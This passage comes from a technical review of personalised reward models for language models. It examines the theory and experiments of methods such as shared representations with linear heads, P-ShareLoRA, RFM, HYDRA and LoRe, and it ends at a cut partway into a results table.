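Choosing k = 5 would satisfy the condition but save nothing. The shared representation could then be the five raters' own reward functions, with each rater's vector selecting one of them. For a linear ψ, this takes 5 × 4,096 + 5 × 5 = 20,505 weights, 25 more than five separate heads. A saving would require the raters' tastes to vary in four dimensions or fewer. This is possible, since Stiennon and colleagues had trained them all to apply the same standard, but the experiment did not test it.

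The better accuracy of the personalised models is therefore not evidence that pooling saved data in the way the theory describes. It does not contradict the theory either, because a model can predict known raters well without the diversity that the guarantee requires. In an appendix, Park and colleagues prove a bound that does not require diversity, but this bound does not shrink as more users join.

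### Whether diversity is necessary

*Personalized Alignment Revisited* (Kang, 2026) claims that a form of user diversity is necessary and sufficient for efficient learning. The paper studies a system that, in each round, receives a question from one of a fixed set of users, offers answers, observes which one the user chooses, and refits a shared representation and linear heads. The system's regret in a round is that user's true reward for the best answer minus their true reward for the answer the system ranks highest.

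Kang proves that if users are diverse enough, the total regret stays below a constant no matter how many rounds the system runs. Otherwise, it grows at least in proportion to the logarithm of the number of rounds. This lower bound applies only to learners that always give every answer at least a fixed fraction of its original probability.

The condition is weaker than the one Park and colleagues use. Let g(x, y) be the difference between the features of some alternative representation and the true features. Kang measures how visible this difference is to users by averaging

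(θ_i · g(x, y))²

over users, prompts and answers. The average must not approach zero for alternatives that have nearly the same heads as the truth but would make the system recommend worse answers. Vectors that span all k dimensions are enough to guarantee this, but directions that never affect anyone's best answer do not matter.

The claim that the diversity condition is necessary is less secure. Kang also assumes that, under every candidate representation and set of heads, each user's best answer beats the next best by at least a fixed margin. An alternative can therefore change a user's best answer only if it shifts the difference between two rewards by at least twice that margin, and an alternative that users can barely detect cannot do this. The paper also assumes that the set of possible models is compact, which rules out ever rarer exceptions. Together, these assumptions seem to make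 the diversity condition hold automatically, in which case the lower bound would never apply.

Kang's theorem for comparisons collected in advance supports the same conclusion. It shows that expected regret falls exponentially with the number of comparisons, and as stated it requires only the margin and compactness conditions, not diversity. This makes sense for a fixed set of users, because a direction that none of them care about cannot affect their rewards. Diversity matters when developers apply the representation to a new user, which Kang's theorems do not cover.

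The paper's simulations do not test whether diversity is necessary, because every case includes it. In the online simulation, ten invented users had tastes in ten dimensions, and each had 100 possible questions with 100 possible answers. Kang ran the system once for 400,000 rounds at each of three settings. In every run, total regret hardly changed after round 200,000. Even in the run where mistakes ended earliest, the last one came in round 102,781, after roughly 10,000 comparisons per user. So even when total regret stays bounded, the system can need far more comparisons than a real person would supply before it stops making mistakes.

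### More raters or more comparisons per rater

Developers who want the trunk to work for new users also have to decide whom to ask. Barreto and colleagues analyse this choice without assuming linear heads or any other particular design. They draw m raters at random from the population that the model will serve and collect n comparisons from each. They then bound the gap between a model's average loss on these comparisons and its average loss over the whole population, with the loss scaled to lie between 0 and 1:

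gap ≤ (1 / 3m) × [g + √(g² + 18gm(V_within / n + V_between))]

V_within is the variance of the loss across each person's comparisons, averaged over people, and V_between is the variance of people's average losses. The bound uses g = ln(2/δ), where δ is the accepted risk that it fails.

The formula follows from treating each rater's average loss as a single observation, with variance V_within/n + V_between. More comparisons per rater reduce V_within/n by making each average more precise, but they leave V_between unchanged because they provide no information about people who were not asked. As n grows with m fixed, the bound therefore approaches a value above zero, whereas it falls to zero in proportion to 1/√m as m grows with n fixed.

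The table gives the bound for some example values: V_within = 0.04, V_between = 0.01 and δ = 5%.

| Raters | Comparisons per rater | Bound on the gap |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | Unlimited | 0.52 |
| 100 | 100 | 0.043 |
| 100 | Unlimited | 0.042 |
| 333 | 30 | 0.020 |
| 10,000 | 1 | 0.006 |

If 100 raters each make 100 comparisons, collecting unlimited comparisons from each of them hardly changes the bound. Spreading the same 10,000 comparisons over 10,000 people makes the bound about seven times smaller. With five raters, the bound is more than half the range of the loss, so it guarantees almost nothing about other people. The TL;DR experiment also chose the most active raters instead of sampling at random, so the bound would not apply even if the experiment had more raters.

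V_between enters the formula because the model has to serve unseen users. If only the five raters would ever use the model, there would be no wider population to misjudge, and collecting more comparisons from them would be the right way to improve it.

The formula applies to a model chosen before seeing the data. Barreto and colleagues prove a similar bound on how much worse a model selected by training is than the best model available. Here, g also contains the logarithm of the number of distinguishable models that training can choose from. If all users have the same preferences, letting the model treat them differently increases this number without improving the best possible predictions. Developers may then need more data to reach the same accuracy, and an ordinary pooled model is often the better choice. If users disagree, the lower loss of the best personalised model may justify the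 extra data. In experiments with simulated users, the accuracy of Barreto and colleagues' design on 500 new users rose with the number of training raters, as the bound predicts.

The bound is lowest when each rater gives a single comparison, but that is a poor way to train personal heads. One comparison provides very little information about a vector of k weights, and no direct evidence of whether two people disagree because of a lasting difference in taste or by chance. Barreto and colleagues extend their bound to new users by treating the fitting of each user's head as part of the model's operation, so every rater has to supply enough comparisons to fit a head.

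*How Many Repeated Pairwise Comparisons Are Needed for Ranking under Heterogeneity?* (2026) cites a 2025 proof that the average of users' true rewards cannot be recovered when each user provides only one comparison. For example, in one population, 30% of people have a reward difference of 6 in favour of answer A, and the other 70% have a difference of 1 in favour of answer B. In a second population, everyone has a difference of 0.05 in favour of B. Under the Bradley-Terry model, A wins about 48.8% of single votes in both populations, but the average reward difference favours A by 1.1 in the first and B by 0.05 in the second.

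Asking each person about the same pair twice would separate the two cases, provided the two choices are independent. People would repeat their choice about 72% of the time in the divided population, compared with 50% in the uniform one. Some existing data come close to the problematic extreme. One dataset described in the 2026 paper has 240,000 votes from 90,000 users, an average of fewer than three per person.

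A practical design would therefore first decide how many comparisons each head needs, then recruit as many raters as the budget allows. If each head needs 30, a budget of 10,000 comparisons covers 333 raters. In the table, the bound for 333 raters is about three times the bound for 10,000 raters with one comparison each, but less than half the bound for 100 raters with 100 comparisons each.

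## Sharing part of every layer

Splitting a network into shared layers and a personal head makes each layer either common to all users or personal to one. P-ShareLoRA, proposed by Liu and colleagues, instead shares part of every layer. It adapts a language model with LoRA, which trains two thin matrices for each weight matrix it adapts. All users share one of the two, and each user has their own version of the other.

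### One shared matrix and one personal matrix

For user i, an adapted weight matrix W becomes

W'_i = W + BA_i

W is frozen and has d_1 rows and d_2 columns. B is d_1 by k and shared by all users, while A_i is k by d_2 and specific to user i. (Liu and colleagues write the personal matrix as W_i in their theory.) A_i reduces a layer's input x to k numbers, and B turns those numbers into a change in the layer's output. Users can differ in which inputs cause a change, but the output can change only in the k directions that B provides. A linear head reverses this order by applying personal weights to shared features.

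Suppose a layer has two inputs and two outputs, and k is 1. Let B be the column (1, 0), user 1's matrix the row (1, 0) and user 2's the row (0, 1). For the input (3, 5), user 1's output changes by (3, 0) and user 2's by (5, 0). If user 2 needed a change in the second output instead, no single B of width 1 would suit both users. A separate rank-1 LoRA for each user could suit both perfectly, so sharing B is more restrictive than using LoRA.

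B is not obviously the right matrix to share. Tian and colleagues and Guo and colleagues shared A because they had found that, after training on different tasks or clients, the A matrices were more alike than the B matrices. Liu and colleagues compared sharing A with sharing B on the five TL;DR raters, and sharing B gave higher accuracy for every rater with both Llama-3 8B and GPT-J 6B. Ban and Ji (2025) also share B and keep several A matrices in ALoRA, a method for training one model on many tasks. They report average accuracy at least comparable to that of other designs with several LoRAs on tasks such as commonsense and mathematical reasoning.

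Similarity is a poor guide, possibly because LoRA training usually starts with random numbers in A and zeros in B. If several copies of A start from the same random numbers and change only a little, they will look alike even if they have learned nothing in common.

### How much sharing saves

The table shows the number of trained weights per user for one 4,096 by 4,096 matrix, with rank k = 8. Each user's count includes 1/N of the weights in the shared matrix B, where N is the number of users.

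| Method | Weights per user | With 5 users | With 1,000 users |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full per-user fine-tuning | d_1 d_2 | 16.8 million | 16.8 million |
| Per-user LoRA | k(d_1 + d_2) | 65,536 | 65,536 |
| LoRA with B shared | k(d_1/N + d_2) | about 39,300 | about 32,800 |

Nearly all of the parameter savings over full fine-tuning come from LoRA. With five users, sharing B reduces the parameter count by another 40%. For a square matrix, sharing B can't remove more than half of the parameters in per-user LoRA, because each user still needs a separate A_i, which is as large as B.

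Sharing B saves less when a matrix has fewer outputs than inputs. In their experiment, Liu and colleagues adapted only the query and key matrices, which determine how much each token attends to the others. In Llama-3 8B, the query matrix is square, but the key matrix has 4,096 inputs and 1,024 outputs, so sharing its B saves at most a fifth of its LoRA weights. At their rank of 32, 5.2 million of the 13.6 million weights in a per-user LoRA are shared and 8.4 million remain personal.

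At 16 bits per weight, each additional user then needs 17 MB instead of 27 MB. That is a small fraction of the 4.4 GB needed for a personal copy of the top ten layers, but about 2,000 times the size of a linear head on 4,096 features. As with per-user LoRA, the system has to run all 32 layers separately for each user, even to score the same answer.

### Three ways to start training

Liu and colleagues test three versions of P-ShareLoRA, which differ only in how training starts. Each trains for three epochs, or passes through the data.

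In the standard start, B is all zeros and each A_i is random, so the product BA_i is zero and every user begins with the original model. In the pooled start, one ordinary LoRA first trains on all the raters' comparisons for two epochs. Each rater then gets a personal copy of that LoRA's A matrix, while all raters continue to share its B. Training continues for one more epoch, with a starting learning rate one third of that in the other versions. The warm-up start shortens the pooled phase to 0.3 epochs and leaves 2.7 epochs for training the personal matrices.

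A short calculation suggests why some pooled training might help. Let G_i be the gradient of user i's loss with respect to the full weight matrix, which shows how the loss responds to small changes in the weights. In the standard start, B is zero, so the first step of plain gradient descent changes only B. If the step size is η, it changes user j's weight matrix by

−η Σ_i G_i A_iᵀ A_j

If all users have the same A, this equals −η(Σ_i G_i)AᵀA, and whatever the users' gradients have in common adds up. But if each user has a separately drawn random matrix, A_iᵀA_j averages zero for any two different users, so the other users' comparisons mostly add noise to user j's model. Later training can align the personal matrices, but after a pooled phase they start out aligned.

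A longer pooled phase helps the model learn what raters agree on, but leaves less time for the personal matrices to learn how raters differ. The best length probably depends on how much the raters disagree and how many comparisons each has supplied.

### The sample-size bound

Liu and colleagues prove a bound on the reward that user i loses because training used an estimated reward function instead of the true one. With N users, n comparisons from each, and constants and logarithms left out, it has the form

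(lost reward)² ≤ k(d_1 + Nd_2) / (Nnν) + kd_2 / n + (1/ν)√(T/N) + b_i

The first two terms fall as n grows. Unless ν (explained below) is close to zero, their sum is roughly proportional to k(d_1/N + d_2)/n, the count in the table divided by the number of comparisons. The corresponding bound for full per-user fine-tuning is proportional to d_1d_2/n. For the example matrix and five users, full fine-tuning would need about 430 times as many comparisons from each person to reduce these terms to the same level.

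The paper says the required number of comparisons is proportional to 1/ε, where ε is the acceptable loss of reward. But the bound limits the square of the loss, which implies 1/ε². Halving the loss would then take four times as many comparisons rather than twice as many. If the correction applies to both methods, the ratio between the numbers of comparisons they need stays the same.

Like the weight counts for linear heads, this ratio between upper bounds is a poor guide to how much data the methods need. In the experiment, P-ShareLoRA fitted about 9.4 million weights per rater, roughly 1,800 for each of the rater's comparisons. The bound gives no useful guarantee with that many weights, yet the models predicted most choices correctly.

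When d_2 is 1 and the reward is linear in the weights, P-ShareLoRA reduces to the shared representation with linear heads that Park and colleagues analysed. The two methods have similar data requirements only when d_2 is small, though Liu and colleagues describe them as similar. The part of the data requirement that other users' data cannot reduce is proportional to k for a linear head and to kd_2 for P-ShareLoRA. With k = 8 and d_2 = 4,096, kd_2 is 32,768.

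### The bias from forcing users to share

The remaining terms depend on how well one matrix B can fit the updates that all users need. A user's update is the difference between the weights that would give their true reward function and the weights at the start of training. These updates, placed side by side, form one wide matrix. T is the sum of the squares of all its singular values except the k largest, which equals the smallest total squared error possible when every update must have the form BA_i.

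If some B of width k fits all users exactly, T is zero and the bias disappears. Otherwise, part of the error remains no matter how many comparisons people supply. In the earlier example, one user needed a change in the first output and the other a change in the second. If both changes have size 1, T is 1, because a B of width 1 can reproduce only one of them.

Averaged over users, the bias in the lost reward is of order (T/N)^(1/4), which falls slowly as users' needs become more alike. If T/N is 0.01, this expression is 0.32, and reducing T/N a hundredfold lowers it only to 0.1. Developers can reduce T by increasing k, but this makes every personal matrix larger. Full per-user fine-tuning does not have this bias, so its bound is lower when there is enough data from each person.

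The average can also be low when a few users are served badly. The term b_i is the squared error that the best shared B leaves for user i, and T/N is the average of b_i over all users. Suppose that 999 of 1,000 users fit the shared structure perfectly and one has a b_i of 1. T/N is then only 0.001, but the bound for the unusual user includes the full 1, and more comparisons from that person would not reduce that term.

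ν is the square of the k-th singular value divided by N. It is large when the users' updates use all k directions substantially. Liu and colleagues interpret a large ν as a sign that users are similar, but similarity alone does not make ν large. If all users needed the same rank-1 update and k were 8, ν would be zero and the bound would be useless. In the best case, the updates use all k shared directions strongly and hardly any others.

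With few users, this condition is easier to meet than the diversity condition for linear heads. A linear head is a single vector, but each user's update to a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix has 4,096 columns, so even one user's update can span all k directions. P-ShareLoRA's theory could apply to the five TL;DR raters, although nobody has measured ν or T for them.

### The experiment on five raters

Liu and colleagues tested the three versions of P-ShareLoRA against pooled LoRA (one LoRA for all five raters), per-user LoRA, and the design that freezes the first 70% of the layers. They used the same numbers of comparisons as the original experiment.

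They show the average accuracies in a bar chart and state exact figures only for their best version and for the best earlier method.

| Model | Best version of P-ShareLoRA | Its accuracy | Best earlier method | Gap in points | Gap in standard errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3 8B | Warm-up start | 74.65% | 73.25% | 1.40 | 1.8 |
| GPT-J 6B | Pooled start | 66.93% | 66.13% | 0.80 | 0.9 |

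The paper attributes the lower figures to "SOTA" (state-of-the-art) algorithms without naming them. The figures most likely belong to the 70% design, because it is the only baseline in the comparison that came from earlier published work. Liu and colleagues introduce pooled LoRA and per-user LoRA as naive baselines.

The last column is an estimate that treats the two accuracies as if they came from separate sets of 6,190 comparisons. By that estimate, neither gap reaches the usual threshold of about two standard errors. The gaps are about 87 comparisons for Llama-3 and 50 for GPT-J.

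Both methods scored the same comparisons, so a paired test would be more precise. Its result depends on how often exactly one of the two models was right. If this happened on 10% of the comparisons, the gaps would be 3.5 and 2.0 standard errors; at 20%, they would be 2.5 and 1.4. The paper does not report this percentage, but others could find it with the released code.

Two further problems make the gaps less convincing. Liu and colleagues mention no repeated training runs, so the effect of random variation in training is unknown. They also chose the best of three versions of P-ShareLoRA using the same comparisons on which they reported its accuracy. This favours P-ShareLoRA, especially because a different version won on each model.

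Even if it were only equally accurate, P-ShareLoRA would save storage. If each rater in the re-run had a separate copy of the top 30% of the layers, as Liu and colleagues imply, the 70% design needed about 2.2 billion personal weights per rater for Llama-3. P-ShareLoRA needed 8.4 million, about 1/260 as many.

### The comparison with per-user LoRA

Per-user LoRA is the more important baseline for deciding whether pooling people's data helps, because it trains a separate adaptation for each rater using only that rater's comparisons. The paper shows per-user LoRA's average accuracy on both models, and its accuracy for each rater on Llama-3, in bar charts without exact figures. Liu and colleagues report that on Llama-3, all three versions of P-ShareLoRA beat both per-user LoRA and pooled LoRA for most of the five raters. The warm-up version was usually the best and reached 78.03% accuracy for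 one rater.

With 1,238 validation comparisons, the accuracy for a single rater has a standard error of about 1.2 percentage points. If the two methods were equally good, P-ShareLoRA would still win on at least three of five raters half the time. The result is some evidence that sharing helps, but the bar chart of average accuracies allows only a rough estimate of how much.

The standard start gives the cleanest comparison with per-user LoRA because neither includes a pooled phase. Liu and colleagues describe the standard start's improvement as significant for three raters, but they report no statistical test. With batches of 128 comparisons, three epochs also give the shared matrix B about 630 updates, while each rater's separate LoRA gets about 126. Both started at the same learning rate. Some of the benefit may therefore come from training B for longer, and more epochs or a higher learning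 rate might have improved per-user LoRA.

The experiment lacks another control for the pooled and warm-up versions. This control would train a pooled LoRA first, then continue training a separate copy of both thin matrices for each user. If it did as well as P-ShareLoRA, the advantage would come from the pooled start and not from sharing B afterwards. *LoRA-generating hypernetworks for efficient on-device LLM generative personalization* (2026) uses this kind of baseline for text generation. It starts each user's LoRA from one shared by all training users and searches over several values for the learning rate.

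Developers could add a new user by freezing B and training only that person's A matrices. But these matrices had 8.4 million weights in the experiment, and Liu and colleagues did not test how many comparisons would be needed to train them.

They also did not run full per-user fine-tuning, although their theory includes a bound for it. Their per-user LoRA is a limited substitute because it trained about 0.2% as many weights as the full Llama-3 reward model has and left the feed-forward part of every layer unchanged.

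## Learning shared reward features, then freezing them

Adding a user to P-ShareLoRA would mean training millions of weights on that person's comparisons. The reward-feature model (RFM), which Barreto and colleagues developed at Google DeepMind, trains only a linear head for each new user, often with 32 weights. Its trunk learns from many raters' comparisons and then stays frozen. In a test with ten comparisons per new user, RFM reached 71% accuracy, compared with 63% for a pooled model. However, all the users were simulated, and they probably disagreed with one another more than real people do on many tasks.

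### Training the trunk and fitting a head

Training requires comparisons tagged with an anonymous identifier for each rater. It works as follows:

1. Developers replace the final layer of a pretrained language model with one that outputs d features, and create a vector of d weights for each rater.
2. For a comparison by rater h, the trunk computes the features of both answers. Subtracting the rejected answer's features from the preferred answer's gives the feature difference δ.
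3. The loss for this comparison is −log sigmoid(w_h · δ), where w_h is the rater's weight vector.
4. Gradient descent updates the whole trunk and w_h, but no other rater's vector.

The formula in the paper lacks the sigmoid. This must be a mistake, because w_h · δ can be negative, and negative numbers have no real logarithm.

When a new user arrives, the developers freeze the trunk, compute the feature differences δ_1 to δ_n for that person's n comparisons, and look for the vector w that minimises

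− Σ_j log sigmoid(w · δ_j)

The feature differences are now fixed numbers, so this is a logistic regression with d inputs and no constant term. It doesn't use the training raters' vectors.

The developers also have to choose d. Barreto and colleagues warn that if d is too large, the model may become a collection of separate reward models, one for each rater, instead of learning features that new users share.

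### Why rater identities matter

A small calculation shows what the identifiers add. Suppose two answers differ in a single feature, by δ, and one rater likes this feature while another dislikes it. Their weights are 1 and −1. The gradient of rater h's loss with respect to δ is

(sigmoid(w_h δ) − z_h) w_h

where z_h is 1 if the rater prefers the first answer and 0 if the rater prefers the second. If the trunk does not yet distinguish the answers, δ is 0 and the sigmoid is 0.5. The rater who likes the feature chooses the first answer, which gives a gradient of (0.5 − 1) × 1 = −0.5. The rater who dislikes it chooses the second, which gives (0.5 − 0) × (−1) = −0.5. Both comparisons therefore push δ upwards, and the trunk learns to tell the answers apart.

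A pooled model has the same weight for both raters. With a weight of 1, the gradients are −0.5 and +0.5, which cancel, so δ stays at 0.

The raters' weights do not need opposite signs at the start. If both start at zero and δ is slightly positive, the first update raises one and lowers the other, and from then on both raters' comparisons strengthen the feature.

Pooled training may leave such a feature in place if the language model already had it. A linear head on a pooled trunk could then still use it, and Barreto and colleagues tested this.

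### Simulated users with 13 tastes

For most experiments, they built RFM from Gemma 1.1 2B, a Google language model with two billion weights, and took pairs of answers from UltraFeedback. They invented users who cared about 13 measurable properties of an answer, including its length, its share of adverbs, its alliteration and how many of its words were synonyms of words in the prompt. Each user liked (+1) or disliked (−1) each property and always chose the answer with the higher total. RFM received only the choices and had to learn its own features.

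The default setup had 60 training raters and 500 new users, and the probability of liking any given property was 0.7. Training used 192,000 labelled comparisons, or about 3,200 per rater, far more than a typical PRISM participant supplied. The table shows accuracy for new users when RFM had 32 features. The margins are 99% confidence intervals over five runs.

| Comparisons per new user | RFM's accuracy |
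|---|---|
| 1 | 54.8% ± 2.2 |
| 3 | 57.5% ± 1.1 |
| 5 | 58.9% ± 0.6 |
| 10 | 70.5% ± 1.8 |
| 30 | 76.6% ± 7.9 |
| 50 | 77.7% ± 3.3 |
| 70 | 78.4% ± 2.2 |
| 90 | 79.0% ± 1.7 |

The pooled model, which needs no comparisons from new users, reached 62.6%, so RFM was worse for users who had given five comparisons or fewer. A new user's head has to learn even the tastes that most people share, although developers could start it from the average of the training raters' weights.

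The jump between five and ten comparisons is surprisingly large. Barreto and colleagues added the three smallest sizes to an existing experiment, so differences between runs may explain part of the jump. The wide interval at 30 also makes it hard to say how much the next 20 comparisons helped.

These users are easier to learn than real people in two ways. As in PersonalLLM, their rewards are weighted sums, which suits a linear head, and their choices never contradict each other. Each user has 13 likes or dislikes, so there are only 8,192 possible users, and 13 perfectly chosen yes-or-no questions could identify any one of them. The choices contain no randomness, so a perfect model would predict them all correctly, but RFM still got about a fifth of them wrong after 90 comparisons.

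Barreto and colleagues also had two larger Gemma models generate 40 answers to each test prompt, then used RFM and the pooled model to each select the answer with the highest reward. With heads fitted to 30 comparisons, the simulated user scored RFM's choice above the pooled model's more often than the reverse, and RFM's lead grew with the number of candidates. This is some evidence that the features also work on text unlike the training answers, which came from other language models.

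### More raters and more disagreement

RFM's accuracy for new users rose as Barreto and colleagues increased the number of training raters from 20 to 100, in line with their bound. With few raters, two tastes may occur together in almost everyone, so the shared layers can merge them into one feature and predict poorly for a new user who has only one of them.

Barreto and colleagues kept the number of comparisons per rater roughly constant, so the model with 100 raters trained on about five times as many comparisons as the model with 20. The experiment therefore cannot show how much of the improvement came from the variety of raters and how much from the extra data. Dividing a fixed number of comparisons among more raters would have separated the two effects.

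The gain over the pooled model also depends on how much users disagree. Barreto and colleagues controlled disagreement with p, the probability that a user likes a given property. Tastes are evenly split at p = 0.5, and everyone has the same tastes at p = 1. As p rose, the gap between the pooled model and RFM narrowed because the pooled model improved much more. With at least 32 features, RFM was already almost as accurate at p = 0.5 as at higher values of p.

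A rough calculation indicates where it should close. If the 13 differences between two answers are independent and vary equally, a pooled model can do no better than add them up. Its accuracy is then

1/2 + arcsin(2p − 1) / π

for p between 0.5 and 1. This gives 50% at p = 0.5, 63% at p = 0.7 and 80% at p = 0.9. The pooled model's measured accuracy of 62.6% at p = 0.7 is close to the limit, so better training could hardly have improved it. At p = 0.9, the limit is about the same as RFM's accuracy with 90 comparisons at p = 0.7, which leaves little room for a gain.

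By the same approximation, two randomly chosen users disagree on 45% of pairs at p = 0.7 and 28% at p = 0.9. The researchers who compared TL;DR summaries disagreed about as often as users at p = 0.9. RFM might offer almost no advantage on a task with so much agreement. People may disagree more about answers to political or personal questions.

In another test, new users had p = 0.65 while p varied among the training raters. Both models were less accurate when the groups differed, but the pooled model lost much more accuracy, especially when the training raters' tastes were almost evenly split. With an even split, a pooled model has no majority taste to learn, but RFM can still learn the features and fit their weights to the new users.

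### Linear heads on a pooled trunk

To find out whether training with rater identities was necessary, Barreto and colleagues froze the trunk of the trained pooled model and fitted a linear head to each new user. They also tested a version of Park and colleagues' design. All the models in the table used Gemma 1.1 2B, the same 500 simulated new users and ten comparisons per user.

| Model | Weights fitted to new users' comparisons | Accuracy |
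|---|---|---|
| Pooled model | None | 62.6% |
| Pooled trunk, linear heads | 1,024 per user | 62.9% |
| Frozen language model, three trainable layers, linear heads | The shared layers and each user's head | 55.4% |
| Frozen language model, five trainable layers, linear heads | The shared layers and each user's head | 52.4% |
| RFM | 32 per user | 70.5% |

Adding personal heads to shared layers trained on pooled data made almost no difference. Barreto and colleagues take this as a sign that features learned without rater identities cannot capture how people differ.

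The result fits the gradient calculation, but the number of features or too little training could also explain it. Ten comparisons determine 32 weights much better than 1,024. The 500 heads also shared 6,000 small updates, in which each user's choices appeared about 384 times. If every head started as a copy of the pooled model's final layer, it may hardly have changed, which would keep its accuracy close to the pooled model's. A fairer comparison would reduce the pooled trunk's output to 32 features and train the heads until their loss stopped falling.

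LoRe, a similar design by Bose and colleagues, falls between the two approaches. *Reward Basis Decomposition for Interpreting Preference Heterogeneity* (2026) gives its reward function as

r_u(x, y) = e(x, y) · V w_u

where e(x, y) is the output of a pretrained reward model, V is a matrix shared by all users, and w_u is the user's weight vector. V can bring out differences that the pretrained model's final layer ignored, but it cannot restore anything missing from e(x, y). The weights in w_u cannot be negative and must add up to 1, so a property that some users like and others dislike needs two columns of V, one for each direction.

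Pretrained reward models are a common starting point. *One Adapts to Any* (2026) compares personalised reward models, most of which use the same pretrained model's output as their features. Such a comparison can show which method uses these features best, but not whether shared layers trained with rater identities would have provided better ones.

### Other ways of adapting to a user

The versions with three or five trainable layers did worse than the pooled model. Barreto and colleagues first trained the whole network for these versions with rater identities, then froze the language model and refitted the layers above it together with the new users' heads. In the procedure they describe, all 500 users label the same ten pairs of answers, so the shared layers have only ten distinct pairs to learn from. Even with 100 pairs, the better version reached 57.1%. Park and colleagues had thousands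 of comparisons from each rater, so this test gives little evidence about how their design works with that much data.

RFM also did better than two large language models, Gemini 1.5 Pro and GPT-4o, whose accuracy was close to chance with ten of a user's earlier choices in the prompt. But the prompt put them at a disadvantage. Its instructions were to judge the quality of the answers impartially and as objectively as possible, not to predict one person's taste, and it presented the earlier choices as help in understanding the task. The simulated tastes, such as a dislike of vowels, also have little to do with quality.

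A further check supports this explanation. For a simulated user who always preferred the answer GPT-4 scored as more helpful, Gemini was right 63.4% of the time without examples and 62.0% with ten. It could predict a preference that matched ordinary standards of quality, but the examples did not help. Both models date from 2024, so the result is weak evidence about what newer models could do with a better prompt.

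RFM had no measurable advantage over variational preference learning (VPL), which infers a user's vector with an encoder. On the four-user version of UltraFeedback-P, RFM reached 61.6% with two to eight comparisons per user, while Poddar and colleagues had reported 61.5% for VPL. The two test procedures differed slightly. The trunk was trained on data from all four users, so the result does not show which method is better for new users.

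Barreto and colleagues did not compare RFM with full fine-tuning for each user. They call it infeasible under their procedure to train all two billion weights separately for each of 500 users. RFM's advantage of eight percentage points is therefore over a pooled model, and a model trained on one user's data might have done better or worse than RFM.

### Reward models in place of users

For a more realistic test, Barreto and colleagues replaced the invented tastes with existing reward models trained on human preferences. Eight models compared answers from UltraFeedback, and ten compared answers from PersonalLLM. In each round, one model served as the new user and the others as the training raters. RFM and the linear heads on a pooled trunk each received 50 of the new user's comparisons.

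RFM matched or significantly beat both the pooled model and the linear heads in most cases. The gain was smaller or absent for some of the reward models, which suggests either their preferences were close to the average or the features learned from the other models did not capture them. Seven or nine training raters are also very few for learning features that should work for anyone else.

Barreto and colleagues removed every pair on which two or fewer reward models disagreed with the majority. With eight reward models, at most five could agree on any remaining pair, so a score that ignored the user could be right at most 62.5% of the time. With ten, the limit was 70%. As with UltraFeedback-P, the filter removed the many pairs on which a pooled model would have done well.

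Barreto and colleagues expect RFM's advantage to be greater with real people, because each reward model already averages over many individuals. That is plausible, but real people are less consistent than reward models, which would make their personal heads harder to fit. The paper includes no experiment with human participants.

### HYDRA, an earlier design with personal heads

In *HYDRA*, Zhuang, Sun and colleagues (2024) had already combined a trained base model with a head for each user. They could not change GPT-3.5's weights, so they trained two small models to personalise it. A reranker chooses which of the user's past texts or ratings to put in the prompt. An adapter then scores eight outputs from GPT-3.5 and selects the best, much as a reward model would. Both learn from whether an output matches what the user wrote or chose, not from comparisons between answers.

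Each personal head is a small two-layer network, so it is larger than a linear head. The base model and the training users' heads are trained together. For a new user, the base model stays frozen and only a new head is trained, as in RFM.

Zhuang and colleagues trained the system on 100 users and tested it on 50 others. They measured what the heads contributed by replacing those in both the reranker and the adapter with a single model for everyone. ROUGE-1 measures how many words an output shares with the user's own text.

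| Task | Measure | Personal heads | One model for everyone |
|---|---|---|---|
| News categories | Accuracy | 0.78 | 0.78 |
| Movie tags | Accuracy | 0.54 | 0.42 |
| Product ratings | Average error (lower is better) | 0.40 | 0.52 |
| News headlines | ROUGE-1 | 0.178 | 0.172 |
| Titles of research papers | ROUGE-1 | 0.434 | 0.385 |

The heads helped on four of the five tasks by these measures. For news categories, accuracy was the same without the heads, but the F1 score fell from 0.40 to 0.31. The F1 score used here gives more weight to rare categories. The test was small, with only 50 users. If each user supplied one test question, the difference for movie tags amounts to six people.

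In another experiment, using other users' data gave better results than using only the new user's history, but updating the whole network on that data worked less well than updating only the heads. Zhuang and colleagues suggest that the whole network had too many weights for the available data, and that its shared knowledge did not transfer perfectly to new users. Their method gives every new user a fresh head, so it is unclear how other people's data could have helped when only the heads changed.

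## Fitting a new user's head from a few answers

Barreto and colleagues trained a whole language model to produce reward features before fitting heads for new users. Most methods that describe a user with a handful of weights need less training. They freeze an existing reward model, learn a few shared reward functions on top of its features, and give each user one weight per function. With so few weights, 5 to 50 comparisons can be enough to personalise a new user's scores. How much this improves on a pooled model depends heavily on how well researchers train the pooled model.

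### Users as mixtures of shared rewards

*LoRe* (Bose, Xiong and colleagues, 2025) builds on Skywork-Reward, a public reward model already trained on pooled comparisons, and keeps it frozen. The features e(x, y) are the 4,096 numbers that enter the model's final layer for each prompt and answer. The shared matrix V turns these features into B scores, the basis rewards, and the user's reward is the average of these scores, weighted by w_u. Bose and colleagues fitted V and the weights of all seen users together, averaging the loss within each user so that people with many comparisons did not dominate. For an unseen user, they froze V and fitted only w_u. They chose B by cross-validation from values between 2 and 50. With five basis rewards and 1,000 seen users, LoRe has 25,480 trainable weights, of which 5,000 are personal. The framework also allows a small neural network in place of V, or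 LoRA in the lower layers, but the experiments used only the linear version.

With two basis rewards, the weights are p and 1 − p, so a single number p between 0 and 1 describes each user. Suppose the basis reward with weight p scores the first answer 1.5 higher than the second, and the other scores it 0.5 lower. The user's reward difference is then 1.5p − 0.5(1 − p) = 2p − 0.5, so users with p above 0.25 prefer the first answer and users with p below 0.25 prefer the second. But if both basis rewards score the first answer higher, the model predicts that every user prefers it, and no number of comparisons from a user who consistently disagrees will change that prediction.

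PAL, which Daiwei Chen and colleagues presented at the ICLR machine learning conference in 2025, also treats users as mixtures, but it mixes prototypes of an ideal answer instead of rewards. A small two-layer network f, on top of a frozen language model, maps answers and ideal points into the same space, and an answer earns a higher reward the closer it lies to the user's ideal:

r_u(x, y) = −‖f(e(x, y)) − f(Qw_u)‖²

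The columns of Q are the prototypes, and w_u contains the user's weights on them. (Bose and colleagues omit the formula's minus sign, but without it the reward would favour the answers furthest from the ideal.) In a second version of PAL, the ideal point depends on the prompt, and the reward is the product of that point and the answer's representation. Bose and colleagues point out that this version is a special case of a weighted sum of basis rewards. On 4,096 features, PAL's shared network has about 2.4 million weights, compared with 20,480 in LoRe's V when B is 5.

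### LoRe's gains over a pooled model

Bose and colleagues compared LoRe with a pooled model that had one trainable linear layer on the same frozen features. The table shows average pairwise accuracy over 20 random splits of the users.

| Dataset | Comparisons per unseen user | Pooled model, seen / unseen | LoRe, seen / unseen |
|---|---|---|---|
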